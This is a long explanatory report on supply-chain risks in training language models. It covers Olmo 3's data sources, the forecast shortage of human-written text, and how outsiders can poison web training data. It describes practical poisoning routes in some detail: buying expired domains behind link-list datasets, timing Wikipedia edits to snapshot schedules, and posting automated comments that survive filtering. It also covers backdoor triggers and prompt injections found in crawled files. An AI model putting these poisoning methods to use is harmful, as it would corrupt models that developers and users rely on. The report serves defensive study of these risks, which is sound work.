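# Supply-chain risks in training large language models: data poisoning, outside data providers and synthetic data

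## Where the training data of a language model comes from

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Its developers run a training algorithm over a very large body of text, and the algorithm adjusts billions of numerical parameters, called weights, until the predictions are good. Almost all of that text comes from outside suppliers. Strangers wrote the web pages, a non-profit collected them, academics and companies published cleaned-up selections, and other language models generated much of the later material. Supply-chain risk is the risk that a supplier's mistake, malice or withdrawal damages the model and the products that people build on it.

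Most developers publish little about their data. An exception is the Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, which released the Olmo 3 family of models in late 2025. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the data and code for every stage and names the outside models used. The version described here, Olmo 3 Think 32B, has 32 billion parameters and writes out its reasoning before it answers. It is small by current commercial standards, and the proportions in a large company's data will differ.

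Developers measure text in tokens, units somewhat shorter on average than an English word. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, teaches the model to predict the next token. Later stages, together called post-training, turn this predictor into an assistant. Olmo 3 also has two stages between pretraining and post-training.

| Stage | What went into Olmo 3 Think 32B | Main outside suppliers |
|---|---|---|
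| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens | Web publishers, Common Crawl, programmers on GitHub, academic authors, dataset publishers |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens, in each of two runs that the team then merged | The same, plus makers of the models that wrote or rewrote text |
| Long-context extension | 100 billion tokens | Academic authors, plus the midtraining suppliers |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 2,253,916 prompts with answers | Publishers of prompt collections; Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose models wrote many of the answers |
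| Preference training | 200,000 pairs of answers | Alibaba, whose models wrote both answers in each pair |
| Reinforcement learning | 104,869 prompts | Publishers of problem sets and tests; Alibaba, whose model judged chat answers |

### The crawl

Common Crawl, an American non-profit founded in 2007, is the largest supplier by volume. It uses a program called a crawler to visit web pages and save copies, which it gives away. Its home page, *Open Repository of Web Crawl Data*, puts the archive at over 300 billion pages. According to Common Crawl's *October 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, that month's crawl took two weeks and saved 2.16 billion pages from 41.4 million hosts, 830 million of them at addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. The home page advertises three to five billion new pages a month, well above the October total. The files are stored on Amazon's servers, and since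 April 2026 Common Crawl has also put parts of them on Hugging Face, a hub where developers share models and datasets.

The archive's contents depend on what web servers send to the crawler. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) notes that pages must be publicly accessible to be included, so sites with paywalls or logins are probably underrepresented. Publishers can ask crawlers not to collect their pages. Publishers, and anyone else who gains control of a site or has permission to edit it, can also change a page before the crawler's next visit. Once a page has been collected, whoever stores the copy could alter it.

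Some websites already publish files for language models to read. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* covers 584,107 such files. A few contained prompt injections, which are text meant to make a model treat it as an instruction. These hidden instructions may not be aimed at training, but they show that an ordinary crawl can contain hostile text.

A good deal of recent web text is also written by AI. Pew Research Center ran an AI-text detector over 10,000 English pages from each of 49 crawls. In the July 2026 sample, 35 percent of pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release showed signs of AI authorship. Only 10 to 15 percent of pages have a date, so the figure may not hold for undated pages.

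### Cleaning

Olmo 3's web data began as 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl snapshots, ending in December 2024. The first step was to extract the readable text from each page's HTML, and the choice of tool has a large effect on what is kept. The Decoder's *Current language model training leaves large parts of the internet* reports an experiment in which researchers at Apple, Stanford and the University of Washington put the output of three common extraction tools through the same filters. Of the pages that passed the filters, only 39 percent did so with more than one tool. One of the three tools often dropped tables and code. The maintainers of a small free software tool can therefore change the contents of a training set without anyone intending it.

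The team next applied crude filters, including a blocklist of spam and adult sites, limits on length, symbols and repetition, and a test for English. These removed 84.6 percent of the documents. Removing duplicates cut the remainder from 38.7 billion to 9.7 billion. The team then trained a small classifier to score quality, using question-and-answer text and chatbot conversations as examples of good writing. The team used the scores to decide which documents to drop and which to repeat, with at most seven copies of each.

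An attacker would gain little by posting the same paragraph on a million sites, because this pipeline removes duplicates, but a single well-written page that scores highly could enter the training mix several times.

Common Crawl pages make up 76.1 percent of the resulting 5.93-trillion-token mix. The 32-billion-parameter model was trained on 5.5 trillion of those tokens. Another 2.6 percent of the mix consists of mathematical web pages that a different group had already selected from Common Crawl, so nearly 79 percent comes from that one archive. Academic PDFs, which the Allen Institute gathered with its own crawler, make up 13.6 percent, and GitHub code makes up 6.9 percent. Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks together make up 0.04 percent.

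The scientific preprints reached the Olmo team through two other datasets, first RedPajama and then Proof-Pile-2. Any error introduced by either dataset's publisher would have reached the team too. The privacy filter also relied on an outside provider. Two of Google's Gemma models flagged personal information in the PDFs and sorted the documents by type, and the team's own rules then removed 4.9 percent of them.

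### Pretraining and midtraining

Pretraining and the two stages after it took about 47 days on up to 1,024 specialised processors. A developer who discovers a bad source afterwards has no easy way to remove its effects, since the reliable remedy is to repeat the training without it.

Midtraining uses far less text than pretraining. The text is more carefully chosen, and most of it is synthetic, meaning that a model wrote or rewrote it. For example, a model from Alibaba's Qwen series wrote comprehension questions and answers about Wikipedia passages. The data that Ettinger and colleagues label synthetic adds up to about 57.5 billion of the 100 billion tokens, though 5 billion of these come from Flan, a collection that puts existing test questions into templates.

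A model whose output is used as training data is called a teacher, and the model trained on that output is called a student. Distillation is training a student to imitate its teacher. The teachers here included Qwen models and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. For one dataset, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini turned Reddit discussions into multiple-choice questions. A false claim in that dataset could come from a Reddit user or from GPT-4o-mini, and the student cannot distinguish between the two sources.

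### Post-training

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. For Olmo 3 Think, the examples were prompts with worked answers. A third of them, about 753,000, were mathematics examples built on the public collection OpenThoughts3, with answers from Alibaba's QwQ-32B. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, answered the chat and safety prompts. The team removed answers that mentioned other model developers, and reasoning that contained too many Chinese characters or reflected Chinese political values, evidently because it expected Olmo to pick up such traits from the models that wrote the answers. This kind of filter removes only the traits that developers think to look for.

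Preference training shows the model pairs of answers and pushes it towards the better one. Historically, people chose the better answer, but Olmo 3 Think's training used a fixed rule that preferred the answer from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters over the answer from one with 0.6 billion. Developers who want human judgement usually buy it from data vendors, companies that sell labels, written answers, expert judgements or training tasks. The vendor, its contractors and anyone with access to their accounts could then also alter the data.

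In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score, so the scoring method is part of the supply chain. A program compared Olmo's mathematics answers with reference answers. The system ran Olmo's code against tests, some of them written by other models, and a Qwen model scored the open-ended chat. Because a wrong test can reward wrong code, the team checked generated tests against a sample solution for each problem. They kept a problem only if its solution passed more than 80 percent of the tests, and deleted the tests it failed. Open-source packages generated the attempts and updated the model's weights, so a compromised package could damage the weights even if every training document were sound.

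### Release and adaptation

The Allen Institute released the finished weights of Olmo 3 to the public, so it is itself a supplier to anyone who builds on the model. Many of these builders fine-tune the model again or attach an adapter, a small file of extra weights for a particular task. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* that an attacker can publish a corrupted adapter on a sharing platform and wait for downloads, without access to anyone's training. The platform's operators, or anyone with the password to a popular account, could also replace a file.

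### Three kinds of failure

The first kind of risk is data poisoning, a deliberate attack in which someone adds or alters training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. For example, a company might post false safety reports about a competitor's heater so that a model trained on them later produces warnings against it. Anyone who asks the model about the heater can see the result.

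A backdoor is harder to notice, because the planted behaviour appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a coding assistant might write sound login pages but leave out the password check when the request names a particular project. The trigger here is the project's name, but Li and colleagues also describe triggers that are long templates, themes or a switch of language. In some experiments, a few hundred poisoned documents have been enough to plant a backdoor.

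Training data can be degraded by accident, as happened several times during Olmo 3's development. The team found test questions, and sometimes whole test sets, in its candidate midtraining data. Much of this material came from Flan and from a synthetic collection by Nvidia. Leaked answers can inflate a model's scores, and here they did so on some tests but not others. The first version of the tool for removing test questions missed a well-known reading test because of a processing bug. In another trial, training examples contained the special markers that separate turns in a chat. The model began to produce these markers in its answers, which the scoring program could then no longer read, and its score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 49.43 to 0.

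Accidents continue downstream. Li and colleagues found in their experiments that fine-tuning on entirely harmless examples can weaken a model's safety training.

The remaining kind is loss of supply or of confidentiality, where the data may be good but the wrong people can see it or the developer can't use it. The Olmo team wanted a strong collection of rewritten Python code but needed one with a permissive licence, so it rebuilt the collection. In comparable trials, the rebuilt version raised a coding score by 5.0 points and the original raised it by 10.3, though using more of the rebuilt version did better. Publishers who close their sites also restrict supply, on a larger scale, when human-written text is already running short. Confidentiality is lost when private material gets into the training data or a developer's own data gets out. The PDF filter existed because a crawl for academic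 papers can also pick up bank statements.

These kinds overlap with the older categories of computer security. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) starts with confidentiality, integrity (correct behaviour) and availability, then adds others. Attacks and accidents both damage integrity, but they need different defences because only attackers adapt. An attacker who knows the filter can write text that passes it, so a filter's success at removing junk is weak evidence that it will stop poisoned text.

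### Why the finished model does not show its sources

Ordinary software has supply-chain problems too, but an investigator can examine the program itself. A compiled program contains the instructions it will carry out, and a specialist can read them, though slowly. If the source code is public, someone else can often rebuild the program and check that the result matches the distributed files.

A language model's weights don't list the documents it was trained on, and they contain no instructions that a person could read. Olmo 3 32B was trained on about 170 tokens of pretraining text per parameter, so its weights cannot hold a copy of all that text. Each document changed many of the weights slightly, and later documents changed the same weights again.

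Two methods can partly reveal what a model was trained on. Training-data extraction recovers memorised passages from the model, and Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note that it works especially well on text that is rare, duplicated or over-represented. Membership inference estimates whether a particular text was in the training data. Either method might help an investigator check a document they already suspect, but neither can list the rest of the training data. Testing a model's behaviour can also miss poisoned data. OWASP, a software-security organisation, warns in *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* that a backdoor may leave behaviour unchanged until its trigger appears.

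Outsiders therefore learn about training data mostly from what developers write about it. Microsoft had promoted its MAI models as trained only on "enterprise grade, clean and commercially licensed data". According to The Decoder's *Microsoft trained its MAI models on unlicensed web data*, the programmer Simon Willison noticed that Microsoft's own technical paper contradicted this by listing Common Crawl among the sources.

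In principle, outsiders could rebuild Olmo 3 as a check, but Ettinger and colleagues estimate that the original work took about 56 days and 2.75 million dollars of computing. Even their published data mixes are reconstructions of what the training runs sampled. The record is unusually full, but it ends at the teacher models that wrote some of the training text. The developers of Qwen, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4.1 have not released the data behind those models, so outsiders cannot trace the text these models wrote for Olmo 3 any further back.

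## The shortage of human-written text

Forecasts that text will "run out" are about a limit on the growth of training sets, since training on a text does not use it up. Developers have improved language models partly by training each generation on more text than the last. At some point, a single training run could include all the usable text that people have put on the public web, and a larger training set would then need data from other sources.

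### How large the stock is

The best-known estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Its paper *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the effective stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion.

Villalobos and colleagues began with the number of pages in Google's index, about 250 billion. Common Crawl's archive suggests that an average page holds 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about four bytes. They combined these figures, allowing for the uncertainty in each, and got 510 trillion tokens. Much of that text is too poor in quality to train on. From two filtering experiments, they judged that developers could use between 10 and 40 percent of web text after removing duplicates. They then scaled the result up, by as much as five times, because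 a model can learn from the same text more than once. The number of distinct usable tokens is therefore lower than 300 trillion, probably between 50 and 200 trillion.

The page count is the least certain input. Its confidence interval runs from 100 billion to 1,200 billion, and the method used to estimate it implies that Google's index has hardly grown in a decade, which is surprising because people keep publishing.

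Training sets for language models had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2010. Villalobos and colleagues combined that trend with a forecast of computing power and got 2028 as the median year in which one training run would use the whole stock, with an 80 percent interval of 2026 to 2032. The forecast assumes that developers choose the mix of model size and text that gives the best model for a given amount of training computation, which is about 20 tokens per parameter. Many developers use far more text than that, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Olmo 3 32B was trained on about 170 tokens per parameter, more than eight times that ratio. If the largest models used five times the ratio, the date would move to 2027, and if they used a hundred times, to 2025.

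A 2022 version of the same paper predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. Two findings then raised the estimate of the available text. Carefully filtered web pages proved as useful as books and scientific papers, which increased the estimate fivefold, and repeating text in training did little harm, which increased it another two to five times. Semafor reported in April 2024 that Stanford's annual AI Index still included the old forecast while Epoch was already revising it.

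### Working out the date

A short formula shows what the date depends on. Let S be the stock, D the largest current training set and g the factor by which training sets grow each year. After T years the largest set holds D × g^T tokens. Setting that equal to S and solving for T gives

T = ln(S/D) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For D, Epoch AI's list of training-set sizes gives 36 trillion tokens for Alibaba's Qwen3, released in April 2025, and 30 trillion for Meta's Llama 4 models. The list also gives 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, without explanation and against only 23 trillion for a smaller model that OpenAI released the same day, so the calculation here leaves it out. For g, Epoch has published two figures. The page with the list says 3.7, and Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report from 2025, says 2.7.

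With S at 300 trillion, D at 36 trillion and g at 2.7, T is 2.12 divided by 0.99, or about 2.1 years. Counting from April 2025, that is June 2027. Other values of S and g give these dates:

| Stock (S) | Growth of 2.7 times a year | Growth of 3.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion tokens | May 2026 | February 2026 |
| 300 trillion | June 2027 | December 2026 |
| 600 trillion | February 2028 | June 2027 |
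| 1,000 trillion | September 2028 | November 2027 |

Doubling the stock adds ln(2)/ln(g) years, whatever S and D are. That is about eight months at the slower growth rate and six at the faster. The tenfold gap between the ends of Epoch's range makes a difference of only 2.3 years at the slower rate. A large error in the estimated stock therefore matters less than one might expect, and finding a lot of new text would add little time while training sets keep growing at these rates.

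The formula's dates are probably too early. It holds the stock fixed, whereas Villalobos and colleagues allowed for growth of up to 10 percent a year. It also counts everything in the largest training set as public human text, although such sets may also contain synthetic text.

### Whether the forecast has held

Up to the spring of 2025, demand grew about as predicted. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in April 2024, and Qwen3's training set a year later had 36 trillion, 2.4 times as many. Two models are weak evidence for a trend, though, and Epoch's list, which ends in August 2025, has only one later entry above 36 trillion, the doubtful one. Companies with the largest models often do not disclose the size of their training sets, so outsiders cannot tell whether a training run in 2026 has come close to the limit.

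Epoch has kept its broad forecast. *AI in 2030* puts the stock between 100 and 1,000 trillion tokens and says the largest training runs could use all of it before 2030. According to Data Stewards, Stanford's AI Index for 2026 still mentions the 2026 to 2032 window. Some people in the industry think the text has already run out. TRT World's *Musk says all human knowledge for AI training already 'exhausted'* quotes Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, as saying this "happened basically last year". The published figures don't support him, since 36 trillion tokens is about an eighth of Epoch's central estimate. He may have meant only the best text, but the quoted remarks contain no numbers.

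The shortage is much nearer in some languages and subjects than it is overall. Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, reports that Chinese makes up 1.3 percent of web content and that the Chinese government plans to build national datasets by 2028. If the same share held for tokens, the indexed web would contain under 7 trillion tokens of Chinese before filtering. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also lists high-quality code, mathematics and medical text as scarce.

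### Text that exists but is off limits

Developers can also lose access to text that is still online. A site's owner can use a robots.txt file to ask particular crawlers to stay away, or can forbid crawling and AI training in the site's terms of service. Neither measure blocks crawlers. Robots.txt is not legally enforceable, and most crawlers ignore terms of service, although breaching them may give the owner grounds to sue.

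To find out how many owners were refusing, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, audited about 14,000 sites behind three public training sets built from Common Crawl: C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. They took the 2,000 sites that supplied the most tokens to each set (3,950 after removing duplicates) and added 10,000 chosen at random from the sites that appear in all three. They used a web archive to reconstruct each site's robots.txt and terms month by month from January 2016 to April 2024. They counted a site's text as restricted if its robots.txt fully blocked at least one crawler from a group that included those of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere, Meta, Common Crawl and the Internet Archive.

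In mid-2023, about 1 percent of tokens in the three sets were restricted in this sense. By April 2024, the share had risen to 5 to 7 percent overall, and from under 3 percent to between 20 and 33 percent among the largest sites. The share rose most on news sites, from 3 percent of their tokens to nearly 45 percent. The rise began right after OpenAI and Google introduced named crawler agents for AI, which site owners could block by name. Terms of service restricted 45 to 55 percent of tokens in some way. Longpre and colleagues forecast that robots.txt files would close off another 2 to 4 percent of all tokens by April 2025, and another 7 to 11 percent among the largest sites.

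The headline numbers overstate what any one company lost, because a site counted as restricted even if it blocked only one crawler. The owners of C4's largest sites had blocked OpenAI from 25.9 percent of the tokens on those sites, Anthropic and Common Crawl from 13.3 percent each, Google's AI crawler from 9.8 percent and Meta from 4.1 percent. Blocking Common Crawl has the widest effect, because it also withholds a site's new pages from every university and non-profit that relies on the archive. Anyone with a copy of C4, which dates from a crawl in April 2019, still has the text that sites have since restricted.

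Refusals on this scale hardly change the exhaustion date. By the formula above, losing 7 percent of the stock brings it forward by less than a month, and losing a third by about five months. The refusals have more effect on the mixture of text. If developers respect them, new training text will contain a smaller share of news, forums and social media and a larger share of company sites and online shops, so more of it will come from people with something to sell.

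Site owners have since gained stronger tools. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default on sites new to its service. It also opened a trial of pay-per-crawl, in which a crawler must pay the site's price to get a page. Unlike a robots.txt file, Cloudflare can refuse the connection, at least when it recognises the crawler.

Larger publishers can negotiate licences. An Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2024) described deals between AI companies and owners of text such as Reddit and news organisations, and linked the deals to the coming shortage. Licences restore access to text for companies that can afford them, but a non-profit like the Allen Institute is less able to pay.

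### What could ease the shortage

The simplest response to the shortage is to train on the same text more than once. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) trained many models on limited data and fitted a formula for how quickly repeated text loses its value. Repetition helped, with diminishing returns, and mixing in computer code allowed a further doubling of the data. According to Villalobos and colleagues' summary of the results, repetition and extra code could make up for a cut of as much as 75 percent in the text. At most, repetition was equivalent to having a dataset 3 to 15 times larger. Epoch capped the gain at five times, because developers normally go through their data only one to four times. The 300 trillion figure already includes this gain, so repetition is not a further reason to expect the text to run out later.

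In a more recent lecture, *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*, the Nvidia researcher Tramel (2026) gives a stricter limit. He says that repetition starts to hurt after about four passes over the data in ordinary models and about two in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Several of the largest open models, including Qwen3, have that design. If Tramel is right, Epoch's upper multiplier is too high for them. He may be partial, however, because he works on synthetic data, the rival remedy.

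Better filtering makes each remaining token more useful but leaves fewer of them. In one experiment that Villalobos and colleagues cite, the best results came from keeping a tenth of the original Common Crawl text. They expect only modest gains from further selection, and note that in this case a dataset three times larger would have helped more. By contrast, OODA Loop's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* reposts a small-scale study, covering 2019 to 2025, that attributes most of the improvement in pretraining to data rather than to changes in the models. Better extraction could also recover text that developers now discard by accident, since each extraction tool loses pages that another would have kept.

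Epoch has become more hopeful that images and video could ease the shortage. In 2024 its researchers estimated that the web held 300 trillion tokens of images and 1,350 trillion of video, and concluded that this wouldn't prevent a bottleneck. Its later report, *AI in 2030*, says that such data might enlarge the public stock tenfold or more. Both estimates depend on the rate used to convert images and video into tokens (the earlier one used about 30 tokens for an image or a second of video), and a token of video may be much less useful for training a language model than a token of text.

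Reinforcement learning needs the least human text. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek R1's reasoning training used tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems to generate trillions of tokens of attempts. SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and that all the gains over 18 months came from post-training. If so, capabilities can improve for some time without more text. But SemiAnalysis attributes the pause in pretraining to technical problems that OpenAI has since fixed, and expects pretraining to contribute to gains again. Reinforcement learning also works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding.

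Developers could also make models larger without adding text. Epoch's calculations suggest that this would give the equivalent of up to a hundredfold increase in computing before progress levelled off. Villalobos and colleagues concluded that some combination of these methods would probably overcome the bottleneck. *AI in 2030* likewise concludes that human-written text might run out by 2030 but that training data as a whole will not.

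### Where developers turn instead

The cheapest way to get more text is to crawl more loosely, by lowering quality filters or ignoring owners' refusals. There is little evidence that scarcity drives developers to do this. Longpre and colleagues found that most crawlers were already ignoring terms of service in 2024, when the largest published training sets were around a twentieth of Epoch's estimated stock of human-written text. Cost and convenience explain well enough why crawlers ignored the terms.

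The evidence on bought data is more mixed. The Associated Press tied the deals with Reddit and news publishers to the shortage, but a licence also protects the buyer from lawsuits and supplies fresh text. TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* ("AI companies are bulk-buying used books") reported in July 2026 that single orders ranged from 1,000 to a million copies and that booksellers' sales had risen fivefold within months. Scarcity or a preference for edited prose would explain those orders. Paying people to write new text for pretraining would be far too expensive. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Developers who buy work from data vendors mostly want particular skills, in much smaller amounts.

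Villalobos and colleagues estimated that closed social platforms and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion tokens of private text. Using this text would delay the bottleneck by only about a year and a half and would seriously violate the writers' privacy. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* also disputes that data has run out, though OpenMined exists to promote access to private data.

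Meta collected training data from its own employees. According to TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project* (2026), the company's Model Capability Initiative began in April 2026 and recorded keystrokes, mouse movements and other workplace activity. Most employees had to take part. In June, sensitive material from the programme became visible across the company. Screenshots seen by Business Insider indicated that it included private conversations, transcriptions and information about performance. Meta paused the programme to investigate and said it had no indication that employees had improperly accessed any data. The programme's stated purpose was to train models on how people use computers. Web pages contain little data of this kind, so the programme addressed a specific gap, and the article does not connect it to the general shortage of text.

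Synthetic data has the clearest link to scarcity, because developers themselves have cited scarcity as a reason to use it. Musk said it was the only way to supplement exhausted human data. Tramel gave two reasons in a lecture, the scarcity of human text and the much lower cost of running a model to generate text. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has emphasized quality, saying in remarks reported by PBS (2024) that it matters more than whether a person wrote the text. The Olmo 3 team discarded human-written web pages while adding synthetic questions and answers, so it can hardly have been short of text in general. It wanted text in a form that is rare on the web. Whether training on synthetic text harms later models depends heavily on how developers mix it with human writing.

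## How outsiders get text into web training data

Most researchers who study data poisoning assume that an attacker can already alter the training set, and measure the effects. An outsider must first get the text in, by putting it on a page that someone will later collect, and the text must survive cleaning. Outsiders usually can't know which pages a developer will use, or when. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two exceptions.

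### Datasets that are lists of links

Some dataset publishers release only a list of web addresses with a caption for each, and every user downloads the files separately. Image collections often work this way, because images are costly to store and many are under copyright. LAION-400M, for example, links to about 400 million captioned images. A file may change after the publisher lists it, so the user can receive something the publisher never saw. Carlini and colleagues use the term "split-view poisoning" for an attack that exploits this gap.

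The attacker needs control of a listed address, and the victim must download the file afterwards without checking it against the original. Anyone can gain this control by buying an expired domain name, then serve new files from the old addresses. The publisher's captions stay unchanged.

In 2022 the team looked up every domain in ten such datasets and checked which of the expired ones were for sale. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 percent of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, a similar collection, for 60 dollars a year. Older datasets had more expired domains. But even on the day COYO-700M came out, 0.1 percent of its images were on domains that an attacker could buy for under 1,000 dollars in total, because some domains had expired during the nearly one year it took to collect the addresses.

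To see whether people still downloaded these datasets, the team bought six expired domains from each, logged the requests and returned only error messages. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 images for each of ten targets. The model they trained on it gave the attacker's chosen label to 60 percent of the target images.

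Language models that train only on text are less exposed to attackers who buy lapsed domains. Common Crawl stores the pages themselves, so a domain's new owner cannot change an old crawl but can change what the next one collects.

### Edits timed to a snapshot

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but volunteers undo most vandalism quickly. Wikipedia forbids crawling its live site and instead publishes copies of the whole encyclopedia, which developers use for training. If a malicious edit is on a page when the copying program reaches it, the edit stays in that copy permanently, even if a volunteer removes it from the live page minutes later. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning.

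The program that copies Wikipedia is easy to predict. At the time of the study, it began copying the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day. It ran several processes in parallel, each copying its share of the articles in order of ID number, at a speed that hardly changed from one copy to the next. Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, also published live progress figures. An attacker could therefore estimate when the program would reach an article by taking the time it needed to reach that article in the previous copy and adding it to the new start time. Most of these predictions were accurate to within about 30 minutes.

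The attack can fail in two ways. The edit may come after the program has passed, or it may come so early that a volunteer undoes it first. For an edit made at the predicted time plus an adjustment a, the expected share of articles poisoned is

A(a) = average over articles of [1 − P(undone before copying)] × [1 if the edit precedes copying, otherwise 0]

The team estimated the first term from 18 months of edit history, in which about 32 percent of reversals took more than an hour. They knew only a time range for when each article was copied, so they used the end of the range that was worse for the attacker. With the best value of a, the result was 0.065, or 6.5 percent of English articles.

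That figure assumes one attempt per article, and a persistent attacker could try again. But it also ignores bans and limits on how fast an account can edit, which would stop anyone who tried to edit hundreds of thousands of articles. The team did not edit any articles. Using the same method, they estimated that 22 of 35 other language editions were easier to poison than the English one, with a median of 8.2 percent.

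### From 6.5 percent of Wikipedia to 0.27 percent of a training set

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, used this result to argue that an attacker could realistically control 0.1 percent of a pretraining dataset. Their example was Dolma, the Allen Institute's earlier training set of three trillion tokens. They estimated that Wikipedia made up 4.3 percent of Dolma, multiplied that share by 6.5 percent, and concluded that an attacker could poison up to 0.27 percent of the dataset.

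The 4.3 percent figure appears to be a misreading. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) lists 4.3 *billion* tokens from Wikipedia and Wikibooks out of 3,059 billion, which is 0.14 percent. *OLMo* (2024), which describes the first model trained on Dolma, gives 3.7 billion tokens for Wikipedia, counted differently. Using the 0.14 percent share, 6.5 percent of Wikipedia is about 0.009 percent of Dolma, roughly a thirtieth of the published figure.

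Even that estimate overstates the poisoned share of the text, because the 6.5 percent counts articles and an edit that adds a paragraph poisons only part of an article's tokens. But some developers repeat Wikipedia during training, which raises its share of the data. The correction also matters less if an attacker needs a fixed number of documents rather than a fixed share of the data. Dolma has 6.2 million documents from Wikipedia and Wikibooks, and 6.5 percent of them is still about 400,000.

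### What the dataset publishers changed

Carlini and colleagues warned the publishers of all ten link-based datasets. Six, four from LAION and two from Google's Conceptual Captions series, now come with cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that let a user check whether a file has changed. The team also added an optional hash check to the most popular download tool. Three datasets released after the team first published its findings came without hashes. Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the timing problem. Carlini and colleagues recommend copying articles in random order, or holding each copy back until volunteers have had time to review recent edits, but they do not report that Wikimedia adopted either change.

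### Comments on ordinary web pages

Wikipedia is a small part of current training sets. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) asked whether an attacker could get text into training data through the rest of the web by posting comments on other people's pages. The attacker does not need to know which pages a developer will choose, but does need to automate posting on a large scale.

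They took 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl archive of December 2025 and ran them through the filters behind Dolma 3, the dataset used for Olmo 3. To avoid harming real sites, they posted nothing. They replaced comments already in the saved pages with short questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, then tracked how many survived. For every million crawled pages, their rates give these numbers:

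| Step | Share that passes | Pages left per million |
|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Text extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| The page passes rules on length, symbols, repetition and blocked sites | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| The page passes the English test | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The result is 0.13 percent of crawled pages. The filters assess whole pages and would have removed most of these pages even without the poison. Pages with their original comments passed only slightly more often than poisoned pages, at 7.2 percent against 5.5 percent. Removing duplicate documents made no difference, presumably because the rest of each page was different. Repeating a paragraph in comments is therefore likely to work better for an attacker than copying an entire page to many sites.

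Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13 percent is higher than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3 documents, 0.067 percent. The comparison is loose because the first figure is a share of pages before filtering and the second is a share of the documents left after filtering. At the 0.13 percent rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final dataset would have to try about 190,000 crawled pages, most of which have no comment section.

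The estimate probably overstates how many pages an attacker could use. It assumes that anyone can post on every page with comments, but the same team found in a separate count that only about 23 percent of comment pages let visitors post without an account. If an attacker could use only those pages, and their comments survived equally often, the inclusion rate would fall to about 0.03 percent. Spam protection that isn't visible in a saved page would lower it further. However, the team confirmed that automated comments worked on test copies of WordPress with default settings, and 85 percent of the comment pages run on WordPress.

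Advertisements did not work as a way to get text into the data. The team examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl pages and found no text from advertisers, because a script normally loads the advertisement after the page opens and Common Crawl does not run scripts. The team then reloaded 10,000 pages in a browser that runs scripts. Most of the advertisements appeared in separate frames that the crawler could not read, and the little text it collected came from Google's automatic suggestions and stray code.

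Some developers have a model rewrite web pages before training on them, so the team also tested what survives when GPT-4o-mini paraphrases the documents. Claims that one product was better than another survived in 65.3 percent of documents, but random characters meant to make a model produce gibberish survived in only 1.2 percent. Harmful answers linked to a trigger mostly survived, but the trigger itself remained in only 6.7 percent of documents. Rewriting therefore protects much better against crude backdoors than against ordinary-sounding opinions.

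Finally, the researchers trained small models, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on data that included poisoned text favouring one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then compared the probabilities each model assigned to two sentences that differed only in which company they praised. The largest model gave the attacker's preferred sentence the higher probability in 52.5 percent of comparisons without poison, 63.7 percent when poison made up 0.001 percent of its training tokens, and 71.5 percent when it made up 0.1 percent. Fine-tuning this model on clean conversations removed almost all of the effect.

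The token rates are hard to compare with the 0.13 percent because a comment fills only a small part of a page. Web pages in the original Dolma average about 660 tokens, and the test comments averaged about 50. If comments reached 0.13 percent of the documents in a training set, they would make up about 0.01 percent of its tokens, the middle of the three rates tested. The estimate also depends on a single set of filters, and commercial developers may use different crawlers and stricter filters.

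### State media in training data

Someone who publishes enough ordinary text can influence a model without using a trigger, and without intending to. Waight, Yang and colleagues examined this in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, May 2026), which reports six studies, five of them entirely or mainly about China.

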